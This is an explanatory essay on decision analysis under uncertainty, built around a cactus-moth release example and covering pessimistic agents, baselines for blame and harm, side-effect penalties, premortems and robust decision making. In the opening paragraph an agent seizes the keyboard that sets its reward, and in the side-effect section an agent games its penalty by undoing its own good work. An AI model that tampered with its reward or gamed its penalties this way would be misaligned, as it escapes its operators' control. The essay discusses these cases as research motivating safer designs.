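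Pessimism may also help when an agent is unsure what its reward measures. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that can't tell whether it earns reward for satisfying its operators or for whatever number appears on a certain keyboard. An ordinary learning agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent would expect little reward from this in the worst case, because the operators would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter present this argument informally and don't claim to have settled it.

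### What caution costs

A pessimistic agent passes up good actions. Release is worth 40.3 when averaged over the conservationist's two models, so she loses 20.3 by choosing to uproot. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers every kind of unprecedented event, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unknown catastrophe may also avoid an unknown cure, unless the mentor tries it first.

If the set of models is too wide, the agent can't choose between its options. Suppose the conservationist moves 0.01 of probability from her own model to one in which both release and uprooting spread a ruinous crop disease. With a β of 0.95 she can ignore that model, but with 0.995 it enters the set and both options have the same worst case. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism of this kind did more harm than good.

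A fixed β avoids the extreme, but its effect, like that of a threshold for small probabilities, depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If the conservationist split her own model into 90 versions with slightly different appetites for the moth, each would have a probability of 0.01. The ecologist's model, at 0.1, would then enter the set first, and she would plan against it even with a β of 0.5.

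Cohen and Hutter respond to the objection that their agent is timid by noting that it can outperform its mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. More generally, they expect a 99% pessimistic agent to use any regularity that it is 99% sure of, and they tentatively suspect that people overlook many such regularities.

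Some learning methods do the opposite and treat unfamiliar actions as good until experience shows otherwise. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that two well-known algorithms from 2002 do this. Such an agent learns fast, which is sensible in a game it can restart, but the approach is a poor way to decide whether to release insects, because a release can't be undone.

The conservationist can overcome her pessimism if she gets evidence. Damage to native plants on a trial island had a probability of 0.05 in her model and 0.6 in the ecologist's. If she runs the trial and finds no damage, the probability of the ecologist's model falls from 0.1 to about 0.045. With a β of 0.95, that model then drops out of the set, so she releases the moth. But under the same rule, she would have rejected this plan in advance. In the ecologist's model, running the trial and releasing the moth if there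 is no damage has an expected value of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−200) = −68. That is worse than uprooting, even if the trial is free, so someone less pessimistic has to order the trial.

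## Choosing what an action is compared with

The conservationist has been judging release partly by comparing it with uprooting. On most accounts, an action's effect, the harm it does and the blame the agent deserves are all measured against some alternative, called the baseline. Changing the baseline can change the verdict even when the facts stay the same.

Suppose the conservationist sends a crew to uproot the pear once on a large farm, and 30 hectares are clear in autumn (the numbers are invented):

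| Baseline | Hectares clear under the baseline | Effect of one uprooting |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10 | +20 |
| The usual practice, two uprootings | 40 | −10 |
| The best available act, three uprootings | 55 | −25 |

She can say that she gained the farmer 20 hectares, and he can say that she lost him 10 or 25.

The baseline doesn't affect which option has the highest expected utility, because it subtracts the same number from every option. It can affect the choice of someone who weighs losses more heavily than gains. Suppose she could instead use a spray that leaves 10 or 54 hectares clear with equal probability, and that she counts each lost hectare double. Compared with doing nothing, the spray scores 22 and one uprooting scores 20, so she prefers the spray. Compared with the usual practice, the spray scores (−60 + 14)/2 = −23 and one uprooting scores −20, so she prefers one uprooting.

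### Blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blame by comparing an action *a* with each alternative *b* that the agent could have taken:

δ = max(0, P(bad outcome if she does *a*) − P(bad outcome if she does *b*))

blame for *a* relative to *b* = δ × (*N* − extra cost of *b*)/*N*

The extra cost is how much more *b* would cost the agent than *a*, or zero if it would cost no more. It reduces blame because we don't usually blame someone for refusing to give up his life to save another. The person judging picks *N*, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger *N* is, the less an alternative's cost excuses the agent. The agent's overall degree of blame is the highest degree calculated for any alternative.

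Suppose the conservationist releases the moth nationwide, with a 0.3 chance of damaging native plants. An island trial first would have cut this to 0.05 at an extra cost of 10, and uprooting would have cut it to 0 at an extra cost of 60 (again, invented numbers):

| Alternative | Fall in probability | Blame if *N* = 100 | Blame if *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial first | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.248 |
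| Keep uprooting | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.282 |

With *N* = 100, her degree of blame is 0.225, because she could have run a cheap trial. With *N* = 1,000, it is 0.282, because cost is then little excuse for not uprooting. If the person judging her forgets that a trial was possible, the figure for *N* = 100 drops to 0.12.

The result also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. If the conservationist thought the risk was only 0.01, using her probabilities would make her almost blameless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't think we should always use the agent's beliefs. A drunk driver may expect to get home safely, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warning about a drug. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warning.

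An agent is blamed for a particular outcome, so a better alternative matters only if it would have made that outcome less likely. In one example, six people will die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever can't save the first five, but it cuts the sixth person's chance of death to 0.2. Leaving aside any drawbacks of pulling the lever, an agent who does nothing has degree of blame 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

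This approach has trouble with groups. If every fisherman has good reason to expect the others to overfish, each can say that holding back would have made almost no difference. Each then gets little blame for the collapse of the stock, even though together they could have prevented it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest also judging the fishermen as a single agent, which would have a degree of blame close to 1, but they leave open how to divide that blame among the individual fishermen.

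A more uncomfortable case is a poisoner whose victim would certainly have died anyway, because someone else was ready to persuade the poisoner to shoot the victim instead. The poisoner causes the death and intends it, but his degree of blame is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and reply that nobody can be certain of such a backup plan. But if the plan were 99% certain to work, his degree of blame would still be at most 0.01, which seems far too low for a deliberate murder.

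Praise needs a different baseline. If we compared Bob doing nothing with every alternative, he would get full credit for Tom's survival because he could have shot Tom. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a praiseworthy act only with a default action, which is usually doing nothing.

### Intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test what an agent intended by fixing some outcomes at the values her action would give them, even if she acts differently. If an alternative action then becomes at least as good for her, those outcomes were her reason for acting. The test uses the smallest set of outcomes that has this effect, and it compares her action only with a chosen "reference set" of alternatives. She intended the best of the results she thought possible, so a surgeon whose patient dies didn't intend the death.

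In one example, an agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. He values each life at 10. Saving anyone costs him 1 in effort, and saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, which costs him 10.5:

Save George: 10 − 1 = 9

Save Tom and Jim: 20 − 1 − 10.5 = 8.5

Do nothing: 0

He saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, we find that he intended to save George, because doing nothing would be worth 10 if George were going to survive anyway. But we can't tell whether he also intended to protect his shoes. If we add saving Tom and Jim to the set, we find that he did, because saving the two men would be worth 19 if his shoes were safe in any case.

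Comparing an action with every alternative doesn't always work. Suppose a philanthropist chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. She values each school and clinic at 1, and either programme costs her 1 to run, so her choice is worth 8 and the other is worth 6. If the five schools would have been supported anyway, the other programme would be worth 9, which is more than her choice, so by the test she intended to support only the schools. If her choice is compared only with doing nothing, the result is that she intended to support both, which is the sensible answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including actions that would be appropriate from different viewpoints, such as the cheapest one and the one that is best for society.

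### Harm compared with a default

According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the most widely accepted account of harm is that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Some philosophers instead define harm as causing something bad in itself, such as pain or disease. But a thief who takes half of someone's lottery prize surely harms her, even though having the other half isn't bad in itself.

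Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

The average covers what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Suppose half of the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have the same recovery rate:

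First treatment: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

Second treatment: 0.8

If the default is no treatment, the first treatment does no harm, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. The harm from the second treatment is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the chance that a patient is allergic and would have survived untreated. This assumes the allergy is unrelated to surviving the disease. The recovery rates alone are consistent with any harm from 0 to 0.2.

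An agent that wants to avoid harm can subtract λ × harm from each option's expected utility, where λ measures its aversion to harm. Richens and colleagues applied this to a model of the drug aripiprazole, based on data from randomised trials. The best dose fell from 19.3 mg a day to 17.3 mg when λ was 100. In the same model, a lower dose could avoid 90% of the harm while losing 2% of the benefit.

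Avoiding harm differs from avoiding risk. In another example, an assistant manages Alice's investment and can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that penalizes variable returns never makes the trade, however large the penalty, because Alice would still be exposed to the market's ups and downs. It shrinks or cancels the investment instead. An assistant that penalizes harm compares its actions with leaving the investment alone, so it doesn't count market losses as harm it caused. If the penalty is large enough, it makes the trade.

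Richens and colleagues also prove that choosing actions by a score based only on actions and outcomes can't reliably avoid harm. Under mild conditions, the way actions lead to outcomes could change so that the score favours a harmful action even though another action would do less harm and be at least as good on average. The proof doesn't show how likely such a change is.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

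- She ends up below the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

One way to test whether an action caused a harm is to change the action, possibly while holding other facts as they actually were. The harm is called "strict" if the alternative action would not in fact have left the person worse off.

Both accounts can handle omissions. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides against it, Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman hasn't harmed him. Richens and colleagues treat not giving as the default action here, and Beckers and colleagues treat having no clubs as the default level. The defaults change if Robin has paid a shop for the clubs, or if he is Batman's caddy and gets a new set every season. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter who relies on tips, but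 not a waiter in a country where nobody expects one.

Harms that would have happened anyway are harder to assess. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so a simple comparison implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. On that assumption, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues do something similar for a thief who robs Bob just before a second thief would have. They count only the direct effect of the first theft and ignore its effect on the second thief.

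Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues don't explain when to ignore an effect. Richens and colleagues reply that it depends on what we want to know, and give two cases with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents someone else from stealing $2. In the other, she shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly instead of under torture. Most people would say that the theft harmed him, but it is much less clear whether the shooting did.

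Holding facts fixed can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a soldier is drowning and his officer doesn't try to save him. One enemy sniper will shoot if the officer tries, and another will shoot if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. Beckers and colleagues' test lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't shoot. A rescue would then have succeeded, so by their test the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues think this is plainly wrong, since no rescue could have worked.

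Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample in which a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the standard medicine is the default action, the harm is zero because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that the default needn't be the proper thing to do. We should compare the doctor's choice with no treatment to find out whether the medicine harmed the patient, and with standard practice to find out whether she was negligent.

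The list of options can matter as much as the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. The self-driving car steers into a fence instead and injures Bob, its driver. Its maker assumes drivers need ten seconds to react, so the only options in its model are hitting the fence and hitting the stationary car. In this model, the self-driving car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, because hitting the stationary car would have been worse. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had warned him. If he is right and we add a warning to the list, the car strictly harmed him.

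Neither account includes a rule for choosing the default, which both sets of researchers regard as an advantage. Leaving the choice open does make clear what people disagree about. But a company that chooses the default for its own product can often pick one that makes the product look harmless.

### Penalising side effects in AI agents

A designer who wants a robot to fetch a box without breaking vases can't list everything it should leave alone. One early approach was to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings:

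score = reward for the task − β × (distance from the baseline state)

where β sets the size of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

| Baseline | What the designer compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent stops changes that other people want |
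| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Inaction from the latest step | The world if the agent had done nothing on this step | The agent ignores damage that doing nothing would also have caused |

In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may take the dish off the belt, because the customer would change the world by eating it.

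Comparing with inaction from the start solves this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi without the agent. But suppose the belt is carrying a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Suppose also that the penalty is 2 for each step that differs from the baseline. If the agent saves the vase with 18 steps left, it ends with 50 − 36 = 14. If it puts the vase back two steps later and lets it break, it ends with about 46. With this baseline, the agent therefore scores higher by collecting the reward and then letting the vase break than by keeping it safe.

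If each action is compared with doing nothing from the latest step onward, the agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt and another if it puts the vase back, so it leaves the vase off the belt. The vase is still intact just after the agent puts it back, so the penalty calculation must simulate both putting it back and doing nothing, far enough ahead for the vase to break in one of them.

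Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds, with 20 runs per combination of baseline and distance measure. A score of 1 meant the best possible behaviour and 0 meant the behaviour they wanted to prevent. In the sushi world, the starting-state baseline scored 0 with two of the three distance measures, while both inaction baselines scored close to 1. In the vase world, inaction from the start scored 0 with several measures, but inaction from the latest step did well with all of them. Penalties with a badly chosen baseline did worse than no penalty, since agents without one scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world.

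The distance measure matters too. One measure counts only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no larger penalty for breaking a hundred. This measure failed with every baseline in a world where the agent could push a box aside or trap it in a corner. A better measure, relative reachability, averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state. If it counts only permanent losses, it also avoids the vase problem that arises when the baseline is inaction from the start, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and adds no penalty.

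Inaction from the latest step can also be a poor baseline. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) reuses the comparison with doing nothing from the latest step, and penalises only changes for the worse. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that impact penalties work only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require the designer to observe the state of the world. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly looked for side effects when testing agents built on language models, and studies training instead.

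A baseline can also serve as a standard of performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this use from side-effect penalties, which use a baseline to limit what an agent changes. It describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a person. The standard in that proposal is the expected performance of an agent that hands over every decision.

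### The alternatives people think of

People usually compare an event with whatever alternatives come to mind. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in their 1986 norm theory that the event itself brings these alternatives to mind, and that people find it easier to imagine an unusual event going normally than a normal event going unusually. Phillips and Knobe give the example of someone who misses a flight because of a traffic jam. She may well imagine a clear road, but she probably won't imagine a surprise ice storm delaying the plane, though either would have let her catch it. In the studies Phillips and Knobe review, people also tended to imagine others acting well rather than badly.

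The same preferences affect what people call a cause. A forest fire needs oxygen, dry leaves and a lit match, but people usually name the match and almost never the oxygen. They also tend to call immoral acts causes, even when the result is neutral or good. Phillips and Knobe cite a 2009 study by Roxborough and Cumby in which people still chose the immoral act when it was extremely likely, so rarity alone doesn't explain this tendency.

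Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas offer a mathematical explanation in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (2023). They propose that people imagine alternatives that are both likely in general and similar to what happened, then call a factor the cause if it correlates closely with the result across those alternatives.

Suppose the leaves are dry 90% of the time and someone drops a match 10% of the time (invented numbers). In each imagined case, each factor has an even chance of staying as it was, and otherwise takes a random value based on its usual frequency. The leaves are then dry in 95% of the imagined cases, someone drops a match in 55%, and there is a fire in about 52%. The correlation with fire is 0.95 for the match and 0.24 for the leaves, so Quillien and Lucas's theory predicts that people will name the match as the cause. Where people drop matches constantly and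 the leaves are hardly ever dry, it predicts that they will name the leaves. Quillien and Lucas report that the theory explained people's judgements better than its rivals in existing data and in new experiments.

Whether this is a bias depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who wants to prevent the next fire should think about matches, since she can't remove the oxygen. Comparing a wrong act with a permitted one makes sense when deciding whom to blame. But the same comparison can mislead someone who wants to know what would have changed the result. Suppose two farmers draw water from a pond that dries up only if both use it, and only one has permission. People will tend to say that the one without permission caused the shortage, though the pond would have kept its water if either farmer had stayed away.

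Comparing an action with what is normal works worst when the normal practice is the problem. If everyone on the farms judges a crew against the usual two uprootings, a crew that does two will seem to have lost the farmer nothing, and nobody will notice the 15 hectares that a third uprooting would have cleared.

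## Checking a finished analysis

An agent can always add another row or column to a finished table, so it needs a way to judge whether the table is good enough to act on. It can add something it left out and see whether a different option ranks first. If the choice stays the same, the omission did no harm.

To measure how much an addition matters, the agent scores both its old choice and its new choice in the enlarged table:

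value of the addition = (score of the new choice) − (score of the old choice)

The difference between the old and new choices' scores is zero if the choice hasn't changed. Both scores have to come from the enlarged table, because a newly listed danger can lower every score and make an improvement look like a loss.

An addition can change the scores a lot without affecting the choice. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, the conservationist gives the moth a 0.6 chance of eating the pear in a drought and a 0.9 chance otherwise, and thinks a drought is as likely as not. With the utilities used so far, release scores 56 if she learns a drought is coming and 89 if she learns it isn't. Both are well above 20, the score for uprooting, so she would release the moth either way and shouldn't pay for a forecast.

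### Adding an outcome and an action together

In her original table, release scored 67 and uprooting scored 20. Let *q* be the chance that the moth attacks native plants, and suppose she values that outcome at −500 whether or not the moth also eats the pear. The numbers in this section's moth calculations are invented.

EU(release) = (1 − *q*) × 67 + *q* × (−500) = 67 − 567*q*

Release scores higher than uprooting when 67 − 567*q* is more than 20, which is true when *q* is below 47/567, or about 8.3%. If she puts *q* at 2%, release scores 55.7 and she still chooses it, so the danger to native plants has not yet changed her decision.

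Now she adds a fenced trial that costs 5. Suppose that if the moth attacks native plants, the trial always reveals it. She goes back to uprooting if the trial reveals an attack and releases the moth if it doesn't.

EU(trial) = (1 − *q*) × 67 + *q* × 20 − 5 = 62 − 47*q*

The trial beats release when 62 − 47*q* is more than 67 − 567*q*. This simplifies to 520*q* > 5, so *q* has to be above about 1%. At 2%, the trial scores 61.1. The table shows what happens when she makes one addition, both or neither:

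| What she adds | Release | Fenced trial | Uproot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 | Not listed | 20 | Release |
| The danger to native plants | 55.7 | Not listed | 20 | Release |
| The trial | 67 | 62 | 20 | Release |
| Both | 55.7 | 61.1 | 20 | Trial |

Adding both gains 61.1 − 55.7 = 5.4 points, but adding either one alone gains nothing. If she tested her omissions one at a time, she would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

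A quick way to check the analysis is to take each outcome that would make the leading option worse and look for an action that would reveal it early, prevent it or limit the damage. Testing every outcome with every action would take too long, since 30 of each make 900 pairs.

The thresholds are more useful than the scores because they show how accurate her guesses need to be. The trial is her best option for any *q* between about 1% and 89%, so she doesn't need a precise estimate. If *q* is 2%, the trial beats release as long as she values an attack on native plants below −230. If the trial reveals an attack with probability *r*, it beats release by 520*qr* − 5, so at *q* = 2% it needs to catch only about 48% of attacks.

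The whole check has five steps:

1. Write down the current choice and its lead over the next best option.
2. Collect possible omissions, especially from people who would have chosen differently, and use Hansson's tests to drop scare stories that apply equally to every option.
3. For each new outcome, find the probability at which the choice would change, and compare it with the evidence.
4. For each outcome that hurts the leading option, add an action that deals with it and score the table again.
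5. Stop when the remaining thresholds are far from anything the evidence supports, or when another round would probably cost more than it gained.

The test can't cover omissions that nobody thinks of, but an agent can check whether it suspects there are any. Steele and Stefánsson describe Evan Piermont's way of doing this. Suppose an agent can already commit to any plan it can conceive of, including plans that respond differently to each contingency. If it would still give something up to delay choosing, it must expect to think of something new. A conservationist who notices this preference in herself shouldn't treat her table as finished.

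### What happened with the moth

The real Australian planners were more careful than the conservationist. According to the Invasive Species Council, they brought in 52 insect species for testing, partly to make sure the insects didn't attack native or commercially important plants, and released 12, including the moth. The moth feeds on cacti, and Australia has no native cacti.

Prickly pear had taken over about 24 million hectares before the first moths were released in 1926. Hindustan Times' *In 1788, prickly pear from the Americas was brought to Australia* (2026) reports that about 80% of the infested land in Queensland was clear by 1933, and 50–60% in New South Wales. The moth had a lot of help. One town sent out up to 14 million eggs a day at the height of the programme, and researchers at UT Austin point out that mass releases of cochineal bugs attacked other parts of the cactus. Results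 were weaker in South Africa, where baboons, rodents and insects ate many of the moths.

The moth's success in Australia made it attractive to people in the Caribbean. *Reproductive Biology and Rearing Improvements of Apanteles opuntiarum* (2024) recounts that they introduced it to Nevis in 1957 to clear native and foreign cacti for cattle owners. The moth reached Florida in 1989. *South American Cactus Moth* (2025), a page from APHIS, the US government's plant and animal health agency, suggests that it spread from island to island or arrived in nursery plants.

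By December 2024 the moth occupied 7.3 million acres (about 3 million hectares) of Texas, according to UT Austin. Prickly pear is native there and shelters quail and other wildlife. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* (2019) describes how Mexico, where cactus is a crop worth over $100 million a year, found the moth on two islands in 2006 and 2007 and eradicated it from both. The Texas researchers have helped develop a wasp that attacks only the cactus moth, and in 2025 they expected releases to begin later that year. Anyone deciding whether to release the wasp faces much the same problem as the conservationist.

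So the moth did become a pest that eats native plants, but on another continent. A fenced trial in Australia would have revealed this risk only if someone had included American cacti and counted damage to them as a loss. The assumption that a trial "always reveals" an attack holds only for the plants included in the trial.

A single good result is weak evidence that an analysis was sound. Suppose that releases based on careless analysis go badly 10% of the time and releases based on careful analysis never do. Someone who started with even odds that an analysis was careful should be only 53% confident after one good result, and would need 28 in a row to reach 95%. A bad result can also be weak evidence about the quality of an analysis. For example, the conservationist's own figures give the moth a 30% chance of failing to eat the pear, so that failure would be only weak evidence that the analysis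 was careless.

An agent may also overlook evidence against its table because it watches only for the outcomes it listed. Steele and Stefánsson make this point, and imagine the conservationist discovering her mistake by chance when she sees a moth land on a native plant. If she had counted only dead cacti, her records would have shown complete success. She could instead plan to survey some things that aren't in the table, such as the health of the plants around the cacti.

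### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

Each threshold above comes from changing one number while keeping the rest at their best estimates. When nobody trusts the best estimates, an analyst can use robust decision making. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, describes this approach. The analyst runs a proposed plan through many models or combinations of assumptions and looks for conditions the failures have in common. She then adds options that cover those conditions and runs everything again. She can wait to estimate how likely the conditions are until she knows which ones matter.

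Suppose the conservationist tries ten values of *p*, the chance that the moth eats the pear, from 10% to 100%, and ten values of *q* from 0% to 18%, which makes 100 combinations. She counts a plan as failing if it scores less than 20, the value of uprooting. Release scores (1 − *q*) × (110*p* − 10) − 500*q*, and it fails in 66 of the combinations.

Next she looks for a simple description of the failures. The condition "*q* is at least 8%" picks out 60 cases, and release fails in 52 of them. Analysts judge such a condition by two figures:

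- Coverage is the share of all the failures that it picks out, here 52/66, or 79%.
- Density is the share of the cases it picks out that are failures, here 52/60, or 87%.

Since most failures involve attacks on native plants, she adds the fenced trial, which fails in only 30 cases. In all of these, *p* is 30% or less, so the moth probably won't eat the pear. She extends the trial to test whether it does, and plans to go back to uprooting if the moth fails either test. If the trial still lowers the score by 5 and is always right, this plan scores 15 + 80*p*(1 − *q*), which is above 20 in all 100 cases.

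With her best estimates of 70% for *p* and 2% for *q*, the extended trial scores 69.9 and the simpler one scores 61.1. Even if *q* is zero, the extended trial beats immediate release by 71 to 67. She could therefore have thought of the extended trial without considering native plants, just by asking how to learn whether the moth works before releasing it everywhere.

The 66 failures don't mean that release has a 66% chance of failing. Half of the cases have a *q* of 10% or more because she chose to include those values. The count also depends on the standard for failure. If she needed a score of 50 instead of 20, even the extended trial would fail in 43 cases.

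Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California. *Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change for Water Management Agencies in the American West* (2010) traces the plan's high-cost outcomes to three conditions: a large drop in rainfall, climate change affecting imported water more than the agency expected, and less rain soaking into the local groundwater.

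Letting the agency adapt the plan as conditions changed reduced the number of high-cost outcomes. Lempert and Groves found that the number fell further if the agency also expanded groundwater storage and water recycling sooner. In that version, the agency would invest more in efficiency and in capturing storm water only if it predicted shortages from its monitoring. Both versions let the agency change course if things go badly, as a trial lets the conservationist do.

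Robust decision making can't find failures that its models don't represent. If a water model doesn't include earthquakes, running it a million times won't show that the plan would fail in an earthquake.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

A team can look for missing outcomes by holding a premortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The team imagines that its plan has already failed badly, and each member writes down reasons why. Explaining a future event as if it had already happened is called prospective hindsight.

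The evidence for the method is weaker than its reputation suggests. Klein wrote that a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study didn't assess the quality of the reasons. The study therefore can't show that people got better at finding correct ones.

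There is better evidence that premortems reduce confidence. Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues, in which 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu using one of five methods. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. This is useful if people were too confident, but it doesn't show that they found the plan's real weaknesses.

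*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad result and listed reasons for it. The comparison groups imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine one.

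The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good result. It also led people to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. The research found no difference in whether people then acted to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction. Participants were working on their own predictions and goals, so a team that discusses a shared plan might do better.

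Gandhi and colleagues treat blaming outside causes as a bias, but it could help someone fill in a decision table, because causes outside the agent's control belong in the columns. The conservationist, for example, would benefit if a colleague imagined the moth eating native plants. However, thinking of outside causes adds no rows. The new danger didn't change the conservationist's choice until she also listed the trial, and other people who think of new dangers but no new actions may likewise carry on as before.

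A team could therefore follow the premortem with a second round, in which members propose an action to reveal, prevent or limit each failure they imagined. This seems sensible, but Gandhi and colleagues didn't test it. A premortem takes little time, so it may be worth doing even if it only occasionally turns up something important, but doing one gives little reason to believe that a list is complete.

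### Signs of a weak analysis and how to repair it

| Sign | Repair |
|---|---|
| The ranking depends on one number that nobody can support | Find the value at which the choice changes. Look for evidence about which side the number is on, or for an option that does well on both. |
| The winner comes from the least-tested part of the model | Allow for the optimizer's curse by lowering its score, then test it on a small scale. |
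| Every option is an irreversible commitment | Add a trial, a delay or a partial version. |
| The list has one serious option and several obviously bad ones | Ask someone who dislikes the favourite to write the strongest alternative. |
| New dangers keep appearing but the choice never changes | For each serious danger, add an action that deals with it. If the choice still doesn't change, stop. |
| Splitting or merging outcomes changes the ranking | Keep the finer description, and split further until the ranking settles. |
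| A trial would have given the same result whether or not the danger was real | Redesign the trial, or give it no credit for revealing that danger. |
| The plan does well in every simulation | Check which dangers the models can represent, and try harsher assumptions. |
| The main support is that a similar plan once worked | Find out how many similar plans failed, and what differed in the place where it worked. |
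| The agent has a response to every listed outcome but would still pay to wait | Keep looking for omissions, and prefer options that leave room to change course. |
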